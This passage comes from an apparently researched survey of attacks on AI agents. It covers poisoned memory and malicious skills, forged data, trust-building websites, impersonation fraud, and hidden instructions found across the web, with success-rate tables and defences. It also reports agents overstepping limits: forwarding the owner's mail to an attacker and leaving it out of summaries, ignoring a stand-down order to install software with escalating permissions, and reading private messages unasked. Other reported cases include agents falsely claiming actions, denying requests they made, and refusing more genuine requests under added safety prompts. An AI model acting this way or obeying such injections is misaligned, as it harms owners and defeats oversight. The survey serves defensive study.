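Walsh then spent several days trying to get the agent to accept the false claim that the attacker's address was the owner's second address. He rarely needed more than four emails to establish such a claim. This time, the hourly email task wrote it into MEMORY.md and USER.md after the third email, so every later session would include it. The attacker could now give orders openly. A final email told the agent to forward all new mail to the attacker and to leave the attacker's messages out of its summaries. The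 agent did both without telling the owner.

Walsh, who presented the attack at the DEF CON security conference in August, calls it "prompt laundering". He tested only one agent and gives no success rate. He also read the agent's logs, which an outsider could not have done, to find out why his first orders had failed. An owner who read the hourly summaries would have seen that someone was trying to trick the agent.

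Even so, the warnings might reassure owners too much. Playing the victim, Walsh saw that the agent had caught the attack, so he deleted the email and felt no need to do more, but the note stayed in memory. Cleaning the memory files later would not have been enough, because the agent had already changed the script that fetched the mail. Walsh advises owners to track every change to these files and to make as many as possible read-only. He expects other agents with automatic memory to have the same weakness, but has not tested them yet.

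### How far poisoned files change an agent's behaviour

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such poisoning leads to harm. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and gave it access to a working Gmail account, the owner's files and the payment service Stripe, which was in test mode so that no money moved. In 12 scenarios, the agent could do something harmful, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger or permanently deleting the owner's mail.

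*Your Agent, Their Asset* tested attacks that first poisoned one part of the agent's stored files, then usually triggered the harm with a request in a new session. In one scenario, the attack planted a false note that the owner regularly issued refunds. Later, someone asked the agent to handle "the usual refund pass". In the project page's example, the agent issued six refunds, worth $867.97. Without the note, it would have asked for confirmation.

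An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking first. The table shows the success rates, averaged over five runs:

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Profile or rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

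In these tests, the team poisoned the memory and profile through chat messages and installed the malicious skills itself. The attacker therefore already had a way to talk to the agent or a skill the owner had accepted, and the figures do not measure how often a web page could take over an agent. The rates cover both planting the poison and triggering the harm. Once poisoned memory was in place, Opus 4.6 caused the harm 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44.2 per cent for the whole attack.

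Training a model to resist bad instructions offers little protection from code that it doesn't read. In the skill tests, Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in a skill's written description only 3.3 per cent of the time, but it ran harmful scripts that came with the skill every time. OpenClaw runs such scripts directly, and most of the models never looked inside them. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused to run them, which lowered its rate for scripts to 77.1 per cent.

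Wang and colleagues then tried several defences. The best was a security skill that made Sonnet 4.5 go through a checklist before acting. It cut the attack success rate to 17.5 per cent for poisoned memory and 9.2 per cent for a poisoned profile or rules, but only to 63.8 per cent for poisoned skills, because scripts bypassed the checklist.

The team also tried to protect the files themselves by telling the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or profile. On average, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent. But the share of legitimate changes that got through, such as recording a contact's details, fell from 100 per cent to between 0.5 and 13.2 per cent, depending on the model. The agents stopped making most changes, without distinguishing good ones from bad. An owner could still approve the legitimate changes, so part of the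 drawback is interruptions rather than lost notes.

### Malicious skills

Installing a malicious skill can give an attacker control of an agent without any web page or email. *ClawdPwned*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, audited 2,556 public skills for OpenClaw and judged 49 (about 2 per cent) likely to be malicious. One took full credit card details and made purchases by itself. Others collected LinkedIn passwords or the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and one put attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory.

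Counts of malicious skills depend on who is counting and how they define malicious. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the company Koi Security that found 341. Some skills are hard to judge because an honest shopping skill also needs card details. But McCauley and colleagues describe several that were clearly malicious, with instructions for OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and personal data from Apple computers.

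One of MITRE's four cases was a proof of concept in which researchers published a poisoned skill on the registry, which was called ClawdHub at the time. They exploited flaws in the registry's software to make the skill seem trustworthy, and MITRE reports that it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. The skill contained a hidden prompt that could lead the agent to run any code on the owner's computer. According to MITRE, an attacker can use such a skill to make the system compromise itself, without having to break in.

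MITRE's other two cases involved more ordinary security faults. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and used them to read the owners' credentials. In the other, clicking a malicious link let an attacker turn off OpenClaw's confirmation requests and take over the computer. OpenClaw's developers fixed the second fault quickly, but McCauley and colleagues estimated that about a third of the OpenClaw servers they found online still ran older versions.

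*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined what OpenClaw's users and developers reported. The study closely analyzed 162 Reddit posts, selected from more than 25,000, and 180 of 358 security reports on GitHub. It found familiar software weaknesses that became more serious when combined with an agent's memory, plugins and credentials, and concluded that no single fix would be enough.

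### An attack in two harmless-looking parts

A scanner can catch a skill that steals passwords, and an injection filter can catch a comment that gives the agent an order. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, due to appear at the ACM Web Conference in 2027) describes an attack that is divided between social media comments and a skill so that neither defense has anything to detect.

The planted comments express an opinion about a product, a politician or a celebrity rumour. They contain no instruction, so they look like ordinary discussion to a filter. The skill, which contains no opinion, summarises social media feeds and tells the agent to remember comments whose wording carries a hidden statistical pattern. The planted comments have this pattern. Each is saved as an opinion seen on social media, with a note on the decisions it might be relevant to, so that the agent will consult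 it when the owner asks about that topic.

The attacker doesn't need to access the owner's computer or know what the owner will ask. But the attack works only if the owner installs the attacker's skill and uses it on a feed that contains the comments.

Seo and colleagues wrote 7,000 comments and tested them on OpenClaw with seven models, using a private copy of a social network. A language-model filter flagged 7 of the comments. When the team added an explicit instruction to save each opinion, the same filter flagged all 7,000. Eight skill scanners, run 20 times each, never flagged the skill, and it passed ClawHub's checks.

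The team then asked the agents for product recommendations and opinions. The table gives the range across the seven models of how often the answer took the attacker's side:

| Subject | Clean memory | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 11–47% | 97–100% |
| Celebrity rumours | 20–49% | 81.5–100% |
| Political issues | 3–31.5% | 87–98% |
| Rival politicians | 0–47.5% | 90.5–100% |

On average, six of the models gave answers that supported the attacker's side at least 96 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did so 91 per cent of the time, up from 41.8 per cent with a clean memory. GPT-5.4 labelled the answers, and five of the researchers checked 5,160 of the labels and agreed with 94.2 per cent of them.

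The bias also affected email. When planted comments favoured a topic, GPT-5.4 mini's summaries of emails about it leaned the same way in 73 to 100 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5's summaries did so less often, with rates as low as 33.3 per cent for celebrity rumours and 50 per cent for politics. When the owner asked for an email but gave no view, both models' drafts leaned towards the attacker's view at least 93 per cent of the time. When the owner asked for a draft expressing the opposite view, GPT-5.5 weakened that view in 86.7 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with at most 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini.

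The attack works best on matters of opinion. Planted support for well-known conspiracy theories about historical events changed the answer in the attacker's favour only 28 per cent of the time. When the team replaced the famous names with invented ones, the rate rose to 63 per cent, which suggests that a model is less vulnerable when it already has knowledge of the subject.

Without the skill's selection and filing rules, the attack mostly failed. With the planted comments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave answers on the attacker's side only 3 to 22 per cent of the time, which was lower than with a clean memory in three of the four subjects. Ordinary comments can still have some influence. In a separate test on genuine Reddit discussions, storing a summary of all the comments raised the share of biased answers from 45 per cent to 55 per cent, and storing only the comments on one side raised it to 73.3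 per cent.

Because the attack depends on the skill, defenders have a chance to catch it by inspecting the skill. A careful reader might wonder why a news summariser decides what to remember by testing for a secret pattern in the wording. But few owners will read a skill that closely, and the scanners missed it.

### Why filtering the memory is hard

Seo and colleagues propose a filter that checks each entry as the agent writes it to memory and removes anything that seems biased. It caught 82.1 per cent of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of neutral comments. It caught only 63.0 per cent of planted entries about politics and 69.3 per cent of those about products, subjects where people legitimately disagree or advertise.

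Like the page detectors described earlier, this filter would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose an agent's memory contains 10,000 entries and 10 of them are poisoned. The filter would produce

$$10 \times 0.821 \approx 8 \text{ correct alarms}$$

and

$$9{,}990 \times 0.056 \approx 559 \text{ false alarms}.$$

About one alarm in 69 would be real, and two poisoned entries would remain. If the filter deleted everything it flagged, the agent would lose 559 harmless notes to remove 8 bad ones. If it asked the owner about each one, the owner would probably stop paying attention.

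The false-alarm rate may differ in real use because the team measured it on neutral comments from a public collection. A personal agent's memory is full of preferences, and the filter could mistake a note that the owner always flies with one airline for bias. But the test also undercounts some successes. If the filter flagged a planted entry as biased about the wrong subject, the team counted a miss, even though the entry would still have been removed from memory.

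### Overreach without an attacker

An agent with broad permissions can exceed what its owner allowed even when no outsider is manipulating it. Developers need to distinguish this from hijacking, because blocking hostile text doesn't stop an agent from misjudging what it is allowed to do.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs a case at a university laboratory that ran six agents. The main agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a developer tool. An oversight agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The oversight agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

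Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded, for discussion, a social media thread about the same tool. The thread was meant for human developers and didn't ask anyone to install anything. The agent began to present the tool as the solution to a problem in the laboratory's system. When its owner said "continué", meaning "keep talking", it treated the word as approval. It added 107 skills, overwrote the list of the 17 it already had, and installed software for the whole computer. When steps failed, it tried others that needed more powerful permissions, and finally tried to run an administrator command, which the system blocked. The owner stopped it after 12 minutes. The oversight agent found one of the unauthorised packages the next day, but nobody found the 107 skills until a fuller investigation days later.

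Cuadros and Maiga propose the term "ambient persuasion" for harmless content that precedes an unauthorised action, but they don't claim to have shown that the thread caused the action. The agent had already shown a preference for installing the tool, its instructions were both to ask first and to be resourceful before asking, and nothing enforced the order to stand down. A software rule against installing packages without approval would have blocked the installation whether it was prompted by an attacker, a news article or the agent's own earlier preference.

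Meta's agent, Muse, brought similar problems to many more people. It launched in September 2026 and soon had more than 10 million downloads. In November, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by the agent. The Straits Times carried the investigation under the title *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. According to the article, Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission and reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not knowingly connected to Muse.

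Reuters, Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group, then asked Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it read them from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with the accessibility permissions intended for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the requests. Muse used broad permissions from its initial setup to reach messages that were already readable on the device, without breaking Signal's encryption. Meta says that people grant these permissions explicitly, but someone who lets an agent see notifications may not realise that they include private messages from other apps.

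Other posts described Muse sending employees bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta called these isolated incidents and blamed many of them on the model inventing information. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were real. According to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, Meta also told Ars Technica that employees use different versions from the public. The posts are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary owners have such problems. The Signal tests are better evidence because the testers observed the access themselves.

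Apple introduced tighter controls in a test version of macOS on 16 November. The Straits Times says this effectively closed the route Reuters had found on the Mac, but IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* adds that permissions people had already granted would stay in effect. Signal blocked screenshots of its app, as it had done on Windows in 2025 to keep messages out of Microsoft's Recall, which regularly captures the screen (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called blocking screenshots an incomplete remedy. In a company post quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, she warned that agents might still retrieve messages from the device's files. Blocking screenshots would also not stop an agent from reading Android notifications.

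xAI's Grok Bot, an assistant for businesses, went looking for data when nobody had asked it to. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two bots on its employees' accounts made 31 unprompted requests over five days to services including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. NewCore's own software held every request for approval, and none reached the data. NewCore sells that software, so it has an interest in the story, but xAI's support team confirmed that the bots were running a built-in background check.

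One owner declined the bot's offers of regular check-ins four times, and it promised to stop offering. The next morning it tried to access every application it had ever been connected to. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes this as the bot continuing after being told to stop. It seems more likely that the check-ins were a separate feature that the owner couldn't turn off in conversation, so the promise had no effect. The bot also denied having made any requests. Its chat history contained no record of them, which may explain the denial, but an owner who relied on that answer would still have been misled.

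NewCore contacted xAI's support on 4 November, and eight days later administrators got a switch to turn off the check-ins, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*. The check-ins are on by default, and they make hijacking easier. EchoLeak's email had no effect until an employee asked a question, but an agent that checks the inbox by itself may read such an email while its owner is asleep.

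## Deceiving the agent without giving it an order

Seo and colleagues planted biased comments in OpenClaw's memory. The comments contained no orders, so a filter that looked for orders missed nearly all of them. Other studies from 2026 describe similar attacks, in which the agent pursues its owner's goal but takes wrong actions because it relies on a forged record, a false identity or a dishonest offer.

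### Forging what the agent trusts

When an agent opens an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. An owner might tell her agent to act only on messages from her manager. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider can defeat that precaution. A stranger sends an email whose body contains text laid out like a second email, with the manager's address listed as the sender. The mail software treats all of the text as one body, but the model may interpret it as two emails, one of them from the manager.

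The paper calls this agent data injection. Let $I$ be the instructions from the owner and developer, $D_T$ the data that the agent's tools vouch for, $D_U$ the untrusted content, and $M$ the model's output. The attacker adds a text $A$ to the untrusted content. Instruction injection succeeds when the model responds as if $A$ were one of its instructions:

$$M(I, D_T, D_U + A) \approx M(I + A, D_T, D_U).$$

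Data injection succeeds when the model responds as if a tool had vouched for $A$:

$$M(I, D_T, D_U + A) \approx M(I, D_T + A, D_U).$$

A language model infers where one field of data ends and the next begins, so a forged entry with roughly the right punctuation can be enough to deceive it. An attack on a database needs exactly the right punctuation because the database follows fixed rules. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forged entries succeeded in 31 to 43 per cent of cases in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33 to 100 per cent of cases in descriptions of web pages. In JSON, using the wrong punctuation made little difference.

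The attack also worked on real products. Browser agents usually number the buttons and links on a page, and the model chooses one by its number. The test used a product review with a fake "Read More" button, labelled with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An owner who asked for a summary of the reviews could end up buying the product. Anthropic's Chrome extension, Google's Antigravity and the web agent Nanobrowser were all vulnerable. Anthropic's extension asked for permission to click, but didn't show what it was about to click or why. The attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which labels page elements with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

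Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran an attacker's command because a forged comment seemed to come from a project's maintainer. They also approved malicious code after reading a record of a review that never happened. They asked the user first, but their explanation repeated the false information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports of these attacks.

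The team then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo, the benchmark described earlier, and tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 with several defences:

| Defence | How it works | Success of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Detects injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether each action fits the owner's request | 45.4% |
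| IsolateGPT | Plans before reading | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes the data's format unpredictable | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Separates the planning model from untrusted content | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Adds labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between data | 0% |

AgentDojo's older instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time against any of these defences. Comparing them with the data injections exaggerates the gap, because the older attacks are not adaptive, but it still shows that defences that resist injected commands give little protection against forged data. Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of them because the agent's actions fit the owner's request.

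CaMeL's normal version performed poorly partly because a bug dropped the labels on some untrusted data. Its strict version stopped every attack but completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the undefended agent. With random field names, the agent completed 83.3 per cent, but an attacker could still add a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a list being totalled.

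### A website that helps first

Forged data exploits the model's difficulty in telling where text came from. But an agent can correctly identify the site it is reading and still trust it too much. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built fake guidance sites that gave a coding agent five pieces of correct, checkable help with an office task. The last page then presented a harmful action as the next step.

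In one case, the agent was processing a travel reimbursement. The site told it to send a payment confirmation in the finance department's name to an outside mailbox before 16:00, a deadline the agent had no way to check. Even without the confirmation, the company's own approval process would have completed the reimbursement a day later.

This attack is a borderline case because the last page does contain an instruction. Unlike most injected instructions, this one continues the owner's task and comes after help that worked.

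The team combined eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or deleting files, to make 56 simulated company systems. An attack counted as a success if the harmful action occurred in at least one of two attempts. Attacks succeeded against Codex, running on GPT-5.5, in 85.7 per cent of the systems, against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash in 67.9 per cent, and against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus in 60.7 per cent, an average of 71.4 per cent across the three agents. Four existing kinds of injection, used without helpful pages before them, had average success rates between 19.6 and 32.1 per cent.

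When the team removed the five helpful steps, the success rate fell from 85.7 to 25.0 per cent on Codex and from 67.9 to 37.5 per cent on ZCode, so the earlier help clearly made the agents more compliant. But when the team kept the help and removed only the invented company rules, Codex's rate fell even lower, to 12.5 per cent. The wording of the last page therefore mattered at least as much as the trust the site had earned. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) found that persuasion can also affect later tasks, as arguments on unrelated topics changed how small models did web research afterwards.

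The attack Xu and colleagues describe requires the attacker to know a good deal about the company's procedures, and an agent has to find the attacker's site. To test whether an agent would find such a site, the team put pages containing only the genuine help on the public web. ZCode found the right page through Bing in 46 of 56 cases and followed its guidance in 43.

Their defence has the agent check whether the owner or a system rule requested a sensitive action, whether the action is necessary, and whether the requester has permission. It reduced successful attacks to zero on two agents, which still completed every task. However, every task in the test could be completed safely without the harmful action, so the necessity check alone could have blocked all the attacks. The defence consisted only of instructions to the model, and the team did not report an attack adapted to it. The rival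 defences were also prompts, written to imitate the original systems, so their results are weak evidence of how those systems would perform.

### Resistance to fraud and resistance to injection

An attacker can also start a conversation with the agent while posing as someone the owner knows. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, across more than 30 simulated apps for uses such as payments, shopping and travel. GPT-5.4 played the attacker and could send messages but couldn't alter web pages or the output of the agent's tools. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away login details.

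One attacker posed as the owner's mother and said his father was in hospital. The attacker asked for $50 for parking and food, then $100 for medicine, $80 for taxis and larger sums. In the easier tasks, the agent could contact the real relative, who would deny the story. In harder tasks nobody answered, and in the hardest an accomplice confirmed the story.

The team ran every task again with injected commands added to the attacker's messages. The table shows the attack success rates for seven of the eleven models:

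| Model | Chinese, deception only | Chinese, with injection | English, deception only | English, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
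| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Adding injections made GPT-5.4 much easier to exploit and Opus 4.6 harder to exploit, probably because Opus noticed the injections and became suspicious. He et al. conclude that resisting social deception and resisting technical injection are independent abilities. They do seem to be separate abilities, but "independent" is too strong, because in the Chinese tests the four models that deception fooled most often also had the highest attack success rates when injection was added. Among the more resistant models, though, a good score on one kind of attack is a poor predictor of the score on the other.

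Some of the resistance was also less useful than it looked. In the Chinese tests, Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done something it hadn't, such as calling the police. When the team added safety instructions to GPT-5.4, deception worked only 0.6 per cent of the time in Chinese, but the model refused 55 per cent of genuine requests in a separate test, up from 45 per cent.

Training gave a better balance between resisting fraud and accepting genuine requests. Training Qwen3-8B on simulated frauds, with rewards for checking claims and penalties for dangerous actions, cut its failure rate in Chinese from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent. The trained model refused only 5 per cent of genuine requests. GPT-5.4 played the attacker in both training and testing, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

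### When another agent is the deceiver

Agents increasingly ask other agents for information or help. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studies what happens when the helper is dishonest. A user authorised an agent to prepare a short briefing but not to publish it, and another agent then asked the first agent to publish it.

An agent that had agreed to prepare a briefing requested unauthorised publication in 43.3 per cent of 60 trials. When another agent cited that agreement as a reason to publish, the rate rose to 96.7 per cent in 60 matching trials. The agreement and the user's permission were the same in both sets of trials. The briefings were still accurate, so checking only the facts would have missed the problem.

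Boots also tested whether information about each report's origins would reduce unauthorised requests, but they rose from 47.5 to 76.25 per cent. A different safeguard showed the agent which claims had support and what the user had permitted, and instructed it to check both. This cut unauthorised requests to 15 per cent without preventing legitimate work. A separate program blocked the remaining unauthorised requests.

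All the agents in this study used one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks. Agents with no earlier agreement asked to publish every time, so the model was already poor at respecting permissions. The study is weak evidence about how often larger agents would fail, but it shows that an agent can know who sent a message without knowing what it may do.

### Buying from a fake shop

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy a certain kettle from the cheapest reputable seller. Most shops charge about £40. An advertisement leads the agent to a fraudulent shop with a familiar brand's logo, a price of £24 and 400 glowing fake reviews. To carry out the owner's request, the agent compares prices, reads the reviews, decides that the shop is reputable and enters the owner's card details.

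Real scams already work this way. *ScamWorld* (2026) describes a top Google advertisement that led to a fake store for the supermarket ALDI, which made false claims of scarcity and displayed trust seals that named no issuer. On test sites built from such scams, agents running on six leading models were deceived 11 to 35 per cent of the time. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same agents recognised many of those that had fooled them. A one-sentence warning made them harder to deceive, but also less likely to finish tasks on legitimate sites.

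The security company Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes an earlier test in which the company created a fake Walmart store with one prompt to an AI website builder. Perplexity's Comet browser bought an Apple Watch there despite the wrong logo and web address, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*. The testers had opened the store's site themselves, so the test doesn't show whether Comet would have chosen it.

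An instruction detector would not flag the kettle shop, because the page contains no order to the agent. A policy on actions could stop the automatic purchase by requiring the owner's approval before the agent pays any new seller, but the owner might approve it after seeing a familiar name and a good price. The shop would fail a source check, because its web address does not belong to the brand and no one other than the seller vouches for the reviews.

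Small changes to the fraud change which check works:

| What the kettle buyer meets | Instruction detector | Approval for new sellers | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake shop with a hidden order to buy | May catch the order | Asks the owner | Catches the shop |
| The same shop without the order | Misses it | Asks the owner | Catches the shop |
| A genuine, familiar shop with a forged button in a review | Probably misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless it checks each part of the page |
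| A seller who was honest for a year and now takes money without delivering | Misses it | Misses it if the owner has bought there before | Misses it |

Agents may need protection even from genuine shops. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes tests in which the shop adds items to the cart without any action by the agent. Ordinary software could catch this by comparing the cart with the user's request before paying.

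### Confirmation, reputation, limits and delays

The agent's most direct defence against a false story is to confirm it independently, through a channel that the fraudster doesn't control. In SEA, attacks succeeded much more often when the agent couldn't reach relatives. An accomplice who answered in a relative's place could make the agent more confident in the lie. No model checked more than 32 per cent of the claims it could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most and still failed in 75 per cent of the Chinese tasks.

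Several confirmations may also come from one dishonest source. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that several services have independently checked a report. Checking a claim properly takes time, may interrupt the owner's family or colleagues, and can reveal the owner's business to them.

A seller's reputation is easier to check because the agent can look it up without contacting anyone. But the websites in Xu and colleagues' study earned the agents' trust by being useful, then exploited it. A rule that favours sellers with long records also shuts out honest new ones, including some of the cheapest. An agent could use reputation to choose where to shop while keeping the same limits on what any seller can make it do.

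Spending limits reduce the loss even when the deception works. They need to cap total spending, because the attackers in SEA often started with small requests. The hospital story includes six requests for money, none above $500, totaling $1,530. A limit of $500 per payment would allow them all. A limit of $200 a day would allow the first two, for a loss of $150, and block the rest. But the daily limit would also block help in a real emergency unless the owner was available to approve it, and it wouldn't protect the password that the same attacker requested.

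Delaying a payment gives the owner time to notice a fraud and makes an invented deadline less effective. In Xu and colleagues' tests, removing the time pressure from the last page cut the attack's success rate from 85.7 to 21.0 per cent on Codex and from 67.9 to 48.0 per cent on ZCode. The tests didn't measure the effect of delays, but the results suggest that delays could help. A delay would be tolerable when buying a kettle, but much less so when buying a flight whose price may rise within the hour. An owner could delay only first payments to new sellers, although that would not stop a trusted seller who turned dishonest.

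### Fraud against many copies of one agent

Much of this is arguably ordinary fraud. Fake shops and false emergencies deceive people too, and many of the remedies are the same, such as removing the advertisement or reversing the payment. These success rates also don't show that agents are easier to deceive than people. Boots, for example, had no human comparison group.

The forged button would not fool a person, who would see only a review with some odd text in it. The other frauds also work on people, but shoppers differ in what they notice, whereas thousands of owners may run the same agent with the same weaknesses. CyberInsider reports Guardio's warning that one trick against an AI could work on millions of users. If an agent falls for 11 per cent of scam sites, far more than 11 per cent of its owners could be at risk, because a fraudster who finds one design that works can show it to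 all of them. Differences in settings and memory, and some randomness in the model, would protect a few.

Like other attackers, the fraudster can rehearse on a private copy of the agent, which avoids the risk of being reported by people they practise on. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* warns that attackers could also learn from the reasoning AI browsers reveal as they work.

When owners share the same software, a developer can protect them all at once by fixing a weakness. But an update can also make agents more vulnerable. Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 25.0 per cent of the systems when ZCode ran on the older model GLM-5.1, and in 67.9 per cent when it ran on GLM-5.3-Flash. The newer model checked less of what it was told before continuing with the task.

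## How common hidden instructions are on the public web

The success rates described so far come from tests in which researchers wrote the hostile text themselves, so they show what can happen when an agent meets an injection but not how often it would meet one. Until 2026, the evidence on how common injections are consisted mostly of single examples, such as the two messages to AI readers that Saxton came across. Several teams have since searched large parts of the web and found that such instructions are rare and mostly crude, and that website owners often plant them to keep AI systems away.

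### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The most detailed count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

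A matching phrase is weak evidence of an injection, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same words. Of 27,860 matches, the team confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to an AI system, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. They reviewed most matches in groups, but accepted every match in an HTTP header, one of the technical fields that a server sends ahead of the page. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. Only the Common Crawl figures can show how widespread injections are, because the team searched the other two services specifically for matching pages.

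Most of the instances are near-copies. The team grouped similar wordings into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95 per cent of the instances. The most common template, an instruction to drop the task and return random numbers, is on 2,722 pages. Another, a request for a story, is on 1,463 pages, all of which belong to two hosts. One site owner can create hundreds of instances by editing the site's layout, so the number of hosts is often a better guide to how many people are adding hidden instructions.

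Site operators were responsible for 81 per cent of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18 per cent were in material such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2 per cent were in users' comments. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so it is a poor guide to injections in comments like the one on Reddit that hijacked Comet.

About 70 per cent of the instances are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and descriptive data for search engines. Page styling hides many of the others, and only 236 were visible to a visitor. But about half of all instances are in headers, and these never reach an agent if its software passes on only the page's text.

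The instructions also tend to stay in place. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection.

### Website owners defending their content

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by their apparent purpose. The rows overlap because one instance can have several purposes:

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
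| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The team classes disruption as offensive, which is debatable. One of its examples is a demand for random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. That sounds like an owner objecting to scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk. Many other demands for nonsense are probably protests of the same kind. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but AI systems don't consistently respect it.

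A protective instruction can still harm the owner of a personal agent. Some job adverts tell AI assistants to start the application by admitting that a bot wrote it, and tell human readers to ignore this. Employers have a fair reason to do this, but an applicant whose agent obeyed would unknowingly send a ruined application.

Other protests are more dangerous. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that tells scrapers to stop and then gives a command to delete every file on the machine. The page's author may only have wanted to keep scrapers away, but an OpenClaw agent with its default permissions could run the command on its owner's computer.

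Unit 42 also included a visible note in its article asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The plain text version had the page's code removed, the HTML version kept the code, and the raw response also included the headers. The fourth format, a snapshot, was a structured description of the page as a browser renders it.

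| Format | Model followed the injection | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. The comparison slightly understates the risk of HTML and raw responses, because long pages overflowed some models' context windows and these failed runs counted as not following the hidden instructions. Leaving them out raises the rates only to about 1.4 per cent for HTML and 0.3 per cent for raw responses. Those rates may still be low, since the small models, which followed the hidden instructions most often, also had the most trouble with long pages. The plain-text rate may be too low as well, because stripping a page removes its headers and any injections in them.

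Small models followed 8.0 per cent of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 per cent for the other groups. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it. Chen and colleagues also observed this behaviour.

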